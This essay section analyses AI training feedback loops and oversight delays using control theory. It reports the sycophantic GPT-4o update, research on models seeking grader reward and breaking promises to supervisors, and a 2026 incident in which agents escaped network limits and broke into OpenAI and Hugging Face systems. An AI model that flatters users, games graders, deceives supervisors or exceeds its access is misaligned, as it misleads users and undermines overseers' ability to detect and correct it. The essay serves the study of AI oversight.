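The proof assumes new test questions in every round, but developers commonly reuse the old ones. A version that scored well by luck is then hard to replace, because every later candidate has to match that score. This may protect the model from harmful changes, but it may also keep a version in place that was never especially good.

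A grader can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and training will then push the model that way. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer describe this effect in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait spreads through a population. In its simplest form the equation is

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z measures how much of the trait a response has, w is the score that determines how often similar responses appear in the next round, and Cov is the covariance of the two. The covariance is positive if responses with more of the trait tend to score higher, so the trait can spread even if nobody deliberately rewards it. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their version of the equation closely matched how traits changed in language models during training.

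Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and users approve of 60% of the flattering answers and 50% of the others. Each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of answer by its approval rate, then rescales the frequencies to total 100%. The share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 54.5% after one round, 86% after 10 and 97% after 20.

A second score can keep flattery from spreading. Suppose an accuracy grader gives flattering answers 0.45 on average and other answers 0.50. Flattery slowly disappears if user approval has less than a third of the total weight, and slowly takes over if it has more. Near one third, a small change in the weights can reverse the direction of training. A developer who looked only at the average score would see it rise whether flattery was disappearing or taking over.

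### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably increased the sycophancy further because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

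Before release, the combined update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and researchers at the company were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

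OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

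Several feedback channels failed, in different ways:

| Source of feedback | What OpenAI could learn from it | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Whether users liked an answer, which is partly a matter of whether it agreed with them | Distorted |
| Trial with a small number of users | Whether those users liked the model | Distorted |
| Tests for sycophancy | Nothing, because the release process had none | Missing |
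| Effects on users over a longer period | Nothing before release | Delayed |
| Remarks by expert testers | That the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong | Ignored |

The trial was a weak check because it was not independent of the training. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to do well for that reason alone. A police department makes the same mistake if it uses a crime forecast to assign patrols and then checks the forecast against those patrols' arrests.

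OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is mainly about the delay. It says the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user can rate an answer within seconds but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

OpenAI did consider the testers' remarks, and the testers had not identified sycophancy as the problem, so "ignored" is a slightly harsh word. A company that cancelled every release that felt slightly off to someone might never release anything. But OpenAI had no rule for what to do when testers' impressions conflicted with good numbers, and it went with the numbers. It has since committed to treating behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement, and said it would add tests for sycophancy.

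We have only OpenAI's account of the cause, which the company called an early assessment. Neither statement reports an experiment that removed the new ratings signal but kept the other changes. Such an experiment would show how much the ratings contributed.

### Thumbs-up and clicks

A thumbs-up has much the same weakness as a click. But a recommender can only choose among existing items, while a chatbot writes its own answers, so training can move it towards whatever kind of answer scores best, including kinds no person has written.

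A developer can undo a bad update much more easily than a platform can undo a change in its users. OpenAI could restore its earlier model in a day because it had kept a copy, but a platform has no copy of its viewers' earlier opinions to restore. Even so, the rollback did not help people who had already acted on the updated model's encouragement.

The episode shows a distorted measurement, not a runaway loop between users and models. Ratings entered the reward, one update made the model more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it. A runaway loop would require each new model to change users' ratings in a way that made the next model more sycophantic. People might come to expect flattery and mark down models that don't offer it, or they might tire of it.

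### When a program does the scoring

Replacing users with an automated grader removes flattery as an easy way to raise the score, but training can still narrow what a model produces. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a language model proposed ways to improve the training of a small AI system. A program ran the proposals and scored the results, and the researchers trained the language model on the scores. Two common ideas accounted for 51 of every 128 proposals at the start of training and 119 of 128 near the end. The model had converged on simple ideas that reliably earned a positive score.

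This resembles the narrowing in Jiang and colleagues' simulated recommender. The model also has the lender's problem, because an idea it no longer proposes gets no score, however good it is.

Whether the narrowing reinforces itself depends on the training method. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) compares what different methods do to two equally correct solutions, a and b, which the model produces with probabilities pₐ and p_b. One method, STaR, trains a model on its own successful solutions. If ρ is the total probability of all correct solutions, then

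rate of change of log(pₐ/p_b) = (pₐ − p_b)/ρ

The right-hand side is positive if a is more common, so a's lead grows until b has almost disappeared. A tiny chance difference at the start determines which solution survives.

Under GRPO, another common method, the rate of change is approximately zero. GRPO favours neither solution, but nothing restores the balance if chance disturbs it. The urn model of policing behaved the same way when two districts had equal crime rates.

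The harm here is a loss of variety, whereas in the recommender models interests or opinions became more extreme. Both solutions are correct, so a test that counts correct answers would not detect the loss of one. A developer would have to measure variety separately.

### Models that respond to the grader

A model can score well because it does what its developers intend, or because it produces whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model give the same answers whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, so their scores can't distinguish them. Engineers face a similar problem in closed-loop identification, where several explanations fit the data equally well until someone varies the controller's rule.

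*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A belief here is information that the model has learned and can act on. The researchers changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described what the grader and some other authority preferred.

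In one set of documents, the grader might prefer double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. A second copy of the model learned the reverse. If R₁ is how often the first copy used double quotation marks and R₂ how often the second did, the measure is

Δ = logit(R₁) − logit(R₂), where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]

A positive value means the model sided with the grader. The researchers used the logit because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further, even if the model is very sensitive to the grader.

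Both preferences had to change at once because, in early trials, a model that learned only one authority's preference often inferred that the others agreed. A model that adopted the grader's favourite style might then have been trying to help its users. Putting the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognised such a prompt as a test and chose the answer they predicted the testers wanted.

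To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b: one to favour the grader, one to favour users and one to favour OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to favour every time. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the version trained to favour users leaned slightly towards the grader. The original model already leaned that way, and the training to favour users had been the least successful.

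They then applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at successive stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They made 36 retrained versions of each copy, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of grader, users, leadership and invented European laws. Later copies followed the grader more strongly when it conflicted with another authority. When two other authorities conflicted, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the documents in general.

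A further experiment involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

| Copy of the model | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

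In both columns, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late copy already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned from the documents, so the large effect came from the documents that described the grader as rewarding honesty. After learning from those, the model became honest in this test, even though it had also learned that its developers wanted the task finished. A developer who ran only tests that appeared to reward honesty might conclude that this model was reliable.

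### How far does the result extend?

This is strong evidence that the behaviour of these copies depended on what they had learned about the grader, because the researchers changed that information directly. The evidence that the dependence grew during training is good but less uniform, with a clear increase in two of the four main sets of coding tasks and mixed results in the other two. Højmark and colleagues considered other explanations, such as later copies learning more from the documents, and concluded that none adequately accounted for the increase. The public never used these copies, and the results don't show how much reward-seeking would have remained after safety training.

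Results from other models are mixed. Outside researchers had trained versions of two open models to cheat on tests, and these versions were more sensitive to the grader than the originals. In gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, and in Kimi K2.5 from 2 to 15. But *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a blog post, reports that the method did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after reinforcement learning. The post describes one person's course project, so it is weak evidence against the original result, but it is a reason not to assume that every run of reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking.

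Models' internal activity also shows signs of grader awareness. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor found signatures of this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A developer who relied on the written reasoning would have missed these cases.

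A recommender may also change its users in ways that raise its click count, but things outside the site influence them too, and they have no particular reason to raise that count. Reinforcement learning changes the model specifically to raise its score. The model is more like the college applicants who drill for a test, and giving it the same kind of test more often would only reward more drilling.

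### Could more varied training make it worse?

Developers usually deal with a bad habit by varying the training. If a game-playing program has learned to run to the right because the coin was always there, they can put the coin somewhere else. They can't do the same for reward-seeking, because satisfying the grader earns a high score in every training task.

*Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a simplified mathematical model of training, hypothesizes that variety may even help reward-seeking spread.

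A simple calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 rounds of training, divided equally among N kinds of task. A skill that is useful for only one kind gets 1,000/N rounds of practice. Now take a general strategy, and let c be the fraction of the practice on one kind of task that carries over to each of the others. The strategy gets the equivalent of

(1,000/N) × [1 + c(N − 1)]

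rounds for each kind. With one kind of task, both get 1,000 rounds. With 100 kinds and c at 0.5, the special skill gets 10 rounds and the general strategy gets the equivalent of 505.

In the essay's model, reasoning about the grader competes with skills specific to each task, and both can eventually earn a perfect score. This reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough. The essay assumes that reasoning about the grader gives an advantage on average, that it carries over to new tasks at least as well as the specific skills do, and that getting better at the task itself doesn't help a model that reasons about the grader. The essay describes the last assumption as probably unrealistic.

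One reader objected that other skills are general too. Arithmetic is useful for many tasks, and learning it has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. Varied training should favour honest general skills for the same reason that it favours reward-seeking, so the argument doesn't establish which it will favour more. A developer could test the hypothesis by training copies of one model on 10 and on 1,000 kinds of task, with equal computing power, and applying the method of Højmark and colleagues to both. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

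### When people and models learn from each other

In a slower loop, people pick up opinions from AI models, and developers train later models on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that this loop could lock in false beliefs, where lock-in means the irreversible entrenchment of a belief. An error that persists for lack of data does not meet this definition, because new data could still correct it.

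In their mathematical model, people and an AI try to estimate some quantity and update their beliefs partly on one another's. If N is the number of agents, λ₁ and λ₂ are the degrees of trust between people and AI in the two directions, the critical point is

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1

The left side works like a loop gain. If one AI exchanges opinions with N − 1 people, each person picks up λ₁ times any error in the AI's belief and passes back λ₂ times that amount. The AI then adds up these contributions.

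The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three values. At 0.9, beliefs converged towards the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards it, but the agents became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false value in every simulation. The agents were treating their own earlier opinions as new evidence when they heard them back from others.

Whether the formula implies that any widely used AI is dangerous depends on how the AI combines its users' opinions. Suppose 500 million users each give the AI's opinions a weight of 0.1. If the AI added up their opinions as if they were independent, the gain would pass 1 once it gave each user a weight above 0.00000002. If it averaged them instead and gave the average a weight of 0.5, the gain would be 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05, however many users it had. Training on text falls between these cases, since a claim that many people repeat has more influence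 than a claim made once, but not proportionally more. The simulations show what happens on either side of the threshold, but finding out which side real models are on would require measuring the weights.

The paper proposes falling diversity of opinion within a group as an observable sign of lock-in. But opinions can also converge because people have learned the truth, so a researcher would need to check whether they were converging on something false, or whether they still responded to new evidence.

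As with recommendations, what people take in affects what they later produce, and the system learns from that. But a recommender usually has some data on users before they joined, or on similar people who see different items. A model that a large part of the public uses can influence the people whose independent opinions might have corrected it. In the extended theorem on retraining, a loop becomes more stable as the share of unaffected data grows. If more writing draws on AI, that share shrinks. Developers could preserve some unaffected data by keeping dated collections of older text, although these can't correct errors about later events.

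## Can the institutions that oversee advanced AI see and act soon enough?

Outside evaluators and governments are supposed to catch the faults that developers miss in their own models. They form outer control loops around the developer, as Google's engineers did around the program that cut quotas. An outer loop helps only if someone notices the problem and can act in time to make a difference.

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) builds these requirements into its definition of control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision behind it, and stop or limit the action in time. Those people must also answer for it if they don't. The paper distinguishes this from technical control, which concerns whether anyone can monitor or stop the AI system at all. A working off switch is of little use if nobody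 has the information or authority to use it.

### Who controls whom

A control structure for advanced AI has the model at the bottom and the public at the top. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with little human involvement, also controls things itself, such as files and other computers. Above it are four overseers:

| Overseer | What it tries to control | Actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
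| Developer | The model | Retrain, restrict, pause or withdraw it | Tests, activity logs, automated monitors, user reports |
| Outside evaluator | The developer's decisions | Ask questions, warn, publish | Whatever access the developer grants |
| Government | Developers | Pass laws, demand records, fine, prohibit | Company disclosures, evaluators' reports, its own inquiries |
| Public | Governments and developers | Vote, sue, stop buying | News, published reports, personal experience |

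The developer can act fastest and most forcefully. Anthropic, for example, temporarily paused some of its AI training in the summer of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). Many developers also write down in advance which tests and precautions they intend to use as their models become more capable. At least 12 companies had such frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). But the developer decides whether to follow its own framework, and it loses time and money if it stops work.

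An outside evaluator has less reason to approve a risky release, but it can't prevent one, so it fails the action condition, one of the four conditions for control. In a control diagram it would be a sensor, whose readings matter only if the developer, a government or the public acts on them.

Governments can force a developer to act, but they depend on others for information. UN India's *AI explained* notes that companies carry out many of the safety assessments of their own technology. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need reliable evidence before they regulate, but the technology may have moved on by the time they have enough. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the European Union's AI Act could delay action against an AI agent because it splits enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and it may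 be unclear who is in charge.

The public often gets the least information about advanced AI. The White House has announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced AI, but the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 79* reports that the government is not releasing it. There may be good security reasons for withholding the framework, but voters can't judge whether the government is checking the right things if they don't know what it is checking.

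### How late can an overseer be?

Control theory gives an exact answer for a simple case. Let x be a deviation, such as the amount by which a system's behaviour departs from what its overseer will accept. It grows at rate a if nobody intervenes. The overseer corrects it in proportion to its size, but only knows what that size was a time T ago:

rate of change of x(t) = ax(t) − kx(t − T)

Here k is the strength of the correction. It must be greater than a, or the correction cannot keep up with the growth. But if k is too large, the overseer keeps correcting a deviation that has already shrunk. It overshoots, restricting the system more than it intended, and then overcorrects in the other direction.

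The largest usable k is the one at which these swings neither grow nor fade. To find it, put x(t) = cos(ωt) into the equation, where ω is the speed of the swings. The two sides match if

a = k cos(ωT) and ω = k sin(ωT)

Dividing the second equation by the first gives tan(ωT) = ω/a, which can be rewritten as

tan(ωT)/(ωT) = 1/(aT)

The tangent of any angle between zero and a right angle is larger than the angle in radians, so the left side is more than 1. The equation therefore has a solution in that range only if aT is less than 1. As aT approaches 1, the largest usable k falls towards a, which is also the smallest usable k, so the range of usable corrections shrinks to nothing.

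A constant correction can therefore hold the deviation only if T, the delay between the reading and the response, is below 1/a, where a is the deviation's growth rate. Uncorrected, the deviation doubles every 0.693/a, so the limit is about 1.44 doubling times, during which the deviation grows by a factor of about 2.72.

A growth rate borrowed from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives a sense of scale. In November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, METR reported that the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the limit is about 5.2 months. METR's March 2025 estimate, a doubling time of about seven months, would have given a limit of about ten months.

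METR's figure measures the length of tasks, mostly in software, not danger. A model that can do twice as much work is not necessarily twice as likely to do harm, and safety measures may improve at the same time. Nobody has measured *a* for the risks that overseers care about most, so 5.2 months is only an illustration.

Oversight becomes difficult well before the limit. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the deviation grows at a rate of about 19% a month, and the table shows which rates of correction would hold it:

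| Delay | aT | Corrections that work, as a monthly share of the observed deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 months | 0.25 | 19% to 109% |
| 2.6 months | 0.5 | 19% to 49% |
| 3.9 months | 0.75 | 19% to 29% |
| 4.7 months | 0.9 | 19% to 22% |
| 5.2 months or more | 1 or more | None |

An overseer that learns of problems after five or six weeks can badly misjudge how strongly to respond and still succeed. With a delay of 4.7 months, it would have to get the strength of its response almost exactly right without knowing the exact growth rate.

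### Ways to tolerate a longer delay

The limit of 1 on aT applies to an overseer that responds only to the size of the deviation. If it also responds to how fast the deviation was growing, the limit rises to 2. An overseer with a perfect forecast could in principle tolerate any delay. It would use the old reading, the growth since then and its own recent corrections to calculate the present deviation, and respond to that.

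Forecasts get less reliable as the delay gets longer. An uncorrected deviation that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. An overseer who underestimates the growth rate by 10% would expect it to grow eightfold, and would respond to a problem about a fifth smaller than the real one. Any error in the initial measurement of the deviation would also grow about tenfold.

An overseer that can stop a system completely only has to do so before the harm becomes irreversible. It does not need to find the right strength of correction. If the harm becomes irreversible when a deviation is eight times as large as when it first became visible, the overseer has three doublings, or 10.8 months, to notice it, understand it, decide and act. But that point may be unknown, and stopping a useful system means losing its benefits. An overseer that expects to be blamed for a false alarm will want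 more evidence first, which takes time.

AI may also speed up oversight, since automated monitors can read activity logs far faster than people. If developers use better models to cut the delay as fast as the growth rate rises, their product, aT, stays the same. That may work for monitoring inside a company, but AI would do much less to shorten a court case or a parliamentary vote.

### From May to July 2026

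OpenAI's security incident in the summer of 2026 shows how long the innermost loop can take. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, examined the incident that September in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel reported that AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions between May and July. The agents also broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

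OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May. Rosenbacke and colleagues, who draw on the panel's brief, write that the engineers did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates of the final days, and other overseers then took further weeks or months to respond:

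| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's engineers see some unauthorised traffic |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether its own data are affected |
| 19 July | An internal OpenAI monitor raises an alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI says so publicly |
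| Late August | METR publishes its investigation |
| 21 September | The UN panel publishes its brief |

OpenAI therefore took seven to eleven weeks to trace the first sign to its cause, depending on when in May its engineers saw the traffic. With a 3.6-month doubling time, a deviation would have grown by 37% to 66% in that time. This is within the theoretical limit, but it applies only to OpenAI, which had direct access to its own logs. The UN panel reported about four months after the first sign.

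The engineers received the signal in May on time but misread it, which in the terms used for feedback channels makes this a case of ignored feedback. OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Hindsight probably makes the traffic look clearer than it was, because engineers at a large company see a great deal of odd traffic, most of it harmless. OpenAI needed a rule about who must investigate unexplained traffic from a test, and how quickly; another sensor of the same kind would not have helped much.

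Hugging Face disclosed the break-in three days before OpenAI's monitor raised the alert, and before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Regulators and most other people would have had no other way to learn of it so soon.

Disclosure then shortened the delay at another company. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. It found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic had not noticed these cases before OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. This supports the UN panel's observation that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. It is also the best argument here for requiring companies to report incidents to one another, or to a shared body, within days.

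Government responses came later and overlapped. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) listed inquiries under way in early November by a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states' attorneys general. None of these inquiries could have affected the incident, but an inquiry can still improve what happens next time.

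Critics also dispute which level of the control structure failed. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN panel treated the incident mainly as a fault in the model rather than a failure of corporate oversight. Nguyen and colleagues make a similar complaint about the inquiries. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), does address the company's part, giving overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But the objection is still useful for reducing delay, because an investigator who examines only why the agents broke the rules will not ask why two months passed before anyone understood that they had.

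### Who may talk to the evaluator?

OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how its models had behaved. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, METR made clear that its review would be brief and would answer a specific set of questions rather than look for every underlying cause. An evaluator in that position relies heavily on the developer's staff to tell it which questions to ask.

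In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company during the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. The parties disagree about whether contact with METR was the reason.

OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to Chan (2026) in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say publicly what information was involved.

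Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, and that he got no further details. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

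These accounts are partly compatible, because someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share information that company policy forbids. Outsiders can't tell whether that happened without knowing what the researchers shared and which rule it broke. OpenAI has legitimate reasons to restrict some information, such as customer data or details of unpatched security flaws.

The dispute could affect the feedback channel regardless of who is right. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and work as they used to. They argued that employees can't tell what is allowed if conduct that was normal one month can lead to dismissal the next. An employee who is unsure may ask a lawyer before answering an evaluator, which delays the feedback, or leave something out,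 which distorts it. The three researchers have an obvious interest in this interpretation, and nobody has measured whether OpenAI's staff now tell evaluators less. A written list of what staff may share, with a deadline for deciding unclear cases, would protect both the company's secrets and the evaluator's access.

### Time to build and time to check

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer publish two numbers for each new generation of AI. The first is how long it took to build, from the start of training until it was ready for release. The second is how long an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose content was fixed in advance. They call the second number "time to check" rather than "time to understand" because a review can end while important things remain unexplained.

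They treat checking that takes longer than building as a warning sign of what they call review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or releases a new generation before anyone has adequately assessed the problems found in the last one. They don't claim that control is lost at that point, since a thorough review may reasonably take longer than training, and a quick one may be excellent.

The debt can grow fast. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every three months, and one team of evaluators needs four months to check each model. If the team starts on the first model as soon as it is ready, it starts on the second a month late, the third two months late, and so on. Two years after the first model was ready, the team finishes reviewing the sixth, which has been ready for nine months, and the developer has built three more. Each review still takes four months, so the published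 time to check would not change. Developers should therefore also publish how long each model waited for its review to start.

A second team would remove the backlog but not the four-month delay. The developer could also agree not to take the next major step until the review is complete. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish such a rule in advance, stating which tests must be finished, which uncertainties must be resolved or openly accepted, and which incidents must be reviewed. A strict rule would slow development to the speed of checking, so the debt couldn't build up.

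A developer that adopted this alone could lose ground to competitors. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore ask only for publication at first, and leave binding stops to a later contract between developers and eventually to law. They also expect developers to manipulate both numbers, for example by starting the building clock late or defining the review so narrowly that it is easy to finish. To prevent this, they propose that an independent supervisor keep the clocks and the raw records, but none exists yet. Three of the four researchers work on tools for recording and reviewing such decisions, so they have a stake in the idea.

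For controlling a growing problem, the total delay matters more than the ratio of review time to development time. An evaluator that takes one month to check a model built in two weeks is slower than the developer but may still be early enough to prevent harm, while one that takes eight months to check a model built in a year is faster than the developer but may be too late. The total delay also includes the time before the review starts and the time someone needs to act on its results. Development and review times would be more useful if developers published those figures too.

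### Have evaluators gained access or time?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the same commitment. A month later the dismissed researchers were urging OpenAI to keep its promise. METR's investigation of the summer's incident is evidence that an outside body can gain access to a company's records, but it took place after the incident and within agreed limits.

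There is less evidence about time. When Rosenbacke and colleagues made their proposal in October, no developer was publishing figures for the two clocks, so there is no record over time to show whether checking is catching up with building or falling further behind.

Access alone also doesn't give evaluators the power to act. Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that a bank supervisor has three things the planned evaluators lack. The bank doesn't choose whether to pay the supervisor, there are known steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the supervisor can forbid something as a last resort. They found no AI developer that had said who outside the company could stop anything. Formal powers are not enough either, since Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers and years of concerns about Credit Suisse, and the bank still collapsed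 in 2023.

### Deciding before the event

A slow institution can still be useful if it decides what to do in advance. Stock exchanges do this by setting how far prices must fall before trading stops automatically. Nobody has to debate a halt while prices are falling, so there is almost no delay.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, recommend something similar for AI agents. Their example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for a researcher. If she approves every message, the agent saves her little work. If she looks only at overall patterns, she may discover a breach of confidence after the harm is done. They suggest that she specify beforehand what the agent may do, what it must never do, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she would review what happened and revise the instructions.

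This moves her attention to the points where she has time to think, but it doesn't remove the feedback loop. The instructions will be incomplete, and she finds the gaps only by inspecting the results. Baum and colleagues accept that this arrangement can create an illusion of control. It also works only if the agent or a separate monitor recognises when to hand a decision back to her.

Laws are much too slow to correct individual deviations. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for many high-risk systems will apply from December 2027, more than six and a half years later. To control a fast process, a law has to tell faster institutions what to watch for and when they must act. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the AI Act does this well for agents, because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and gives regulators mainly occasional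 checks. With annual inspections, even the best inspectors would find some problems nearly a year late.

### When institutions need people less

All these repairs assume that someone at the top of the control structure is still willing and able to correct the system. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a much slower feedback loop could make that assumption less likely to hold. Its scenario does not require a sudden advance in AI or an AI system that tries to seize power.

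Their argument starts from the claim that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Culture needs people to create it and pass it on. Voting and consumer choice also push institutions to serve people, but institutions take votes and choices seriously partly because they depend on the people making them.

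If AI can do the same work more cheaply, each company or government has a reason to replace people with it. Institutions then depend on people less and have less reason to respond to them. As people lose influence, they find it harder to pass laws that would slow the replacement, so it continues. Changes in one area can spread to others, for example if companies that employ few people spend their profits on lobbying, or if AI-made media shape what voters want.

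Whether this runs away depends on the loop gain. If each loss of influence leads, through weaker laws, to another loss half as large, the total levels off at twice the first loss. If each leads to another that is 10% larger, the losses continue until people have no influence left.

The main danger in this loop is weak correction rather than delay. If the loss of influence doubled every ten years, the formula would allow an overseer a delay of more than 14 years. But people's influence over their institutions is part of the correction, k, so losing that influence lowers k. If k falls below the growth rate a, the deviation keeps growing even if everyone sees it immediately, and faster monitoring and better evaluators would not help.

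However, institutions do look after many people whose work they don't need. Pensioners, for example, are politically powerful in many democracies. They have votes, property and legal rights, which people might keep if AI did most of the work. The comparison is not conclusive, because pensioners live in countries that still depend on the labour of younger people, and no large country has yet had an economy that could do without its population's work.

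Governments that live on oil revenue are a closer comparison, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Some political scientists argue that oil money makes governments less accountable, though others dispute how general the pattern is. Norway became rich from oil and remained a strong democracy, perhaps because its democratic institutions were already well established. If so, what people do to secure their rights before AI replaces their work could matter a great deal.

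Another reason for doubt is that AI systems that faithfully served their users could warn them that they were losing influence and help them resist. Kulveit and colleagues think this would not be enough, because competition would still reward whoever handed over more decisions. An AI adviser could correctly tell each company that it would gain by replacing its staff, and the combined result could still be one that the companies' owners didn't want. Governments have sometimes solved such problems, as with child labour laws, but they did so while they still needed the people who demanded those laws.

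The owners of AI companies or the heads of governments might also keep control while everyone else lost it. That would be an extreme concentration of power, not the disempowerment of humanity as a whole. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because the people in control could correct the system but might not want to.

The reinforcing loop in this argument is plausible, but nobody has measured its gain. Researchers could begin by tracking what share of each government's revenue comes from taxes on work, and how often its policies change when public opinion does. They would have to follow many countries for years to find out whether governments become less responsive as that share falls, and whether less responsive governments then allow faster replacement of workers. If both effects were weak, the loop would die out by itself.

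## Does the analysis of present-day loops carry over to advanced AI?

Control theory and STPA help to explain what goes wrong with crime forecasts, video feeds and loans. The case for using them on advanced AI is an argument with three premises:

1. Present-day feedback loops do harm through faulty feedback, even when every part works as designed.
2. Oversight of advanced AI has the same structure as these loops.
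3. The conditions that make the diagnosis and the repairs work for present-day loops also hold for advanced AI.

If all three are true, the analysis carries over.

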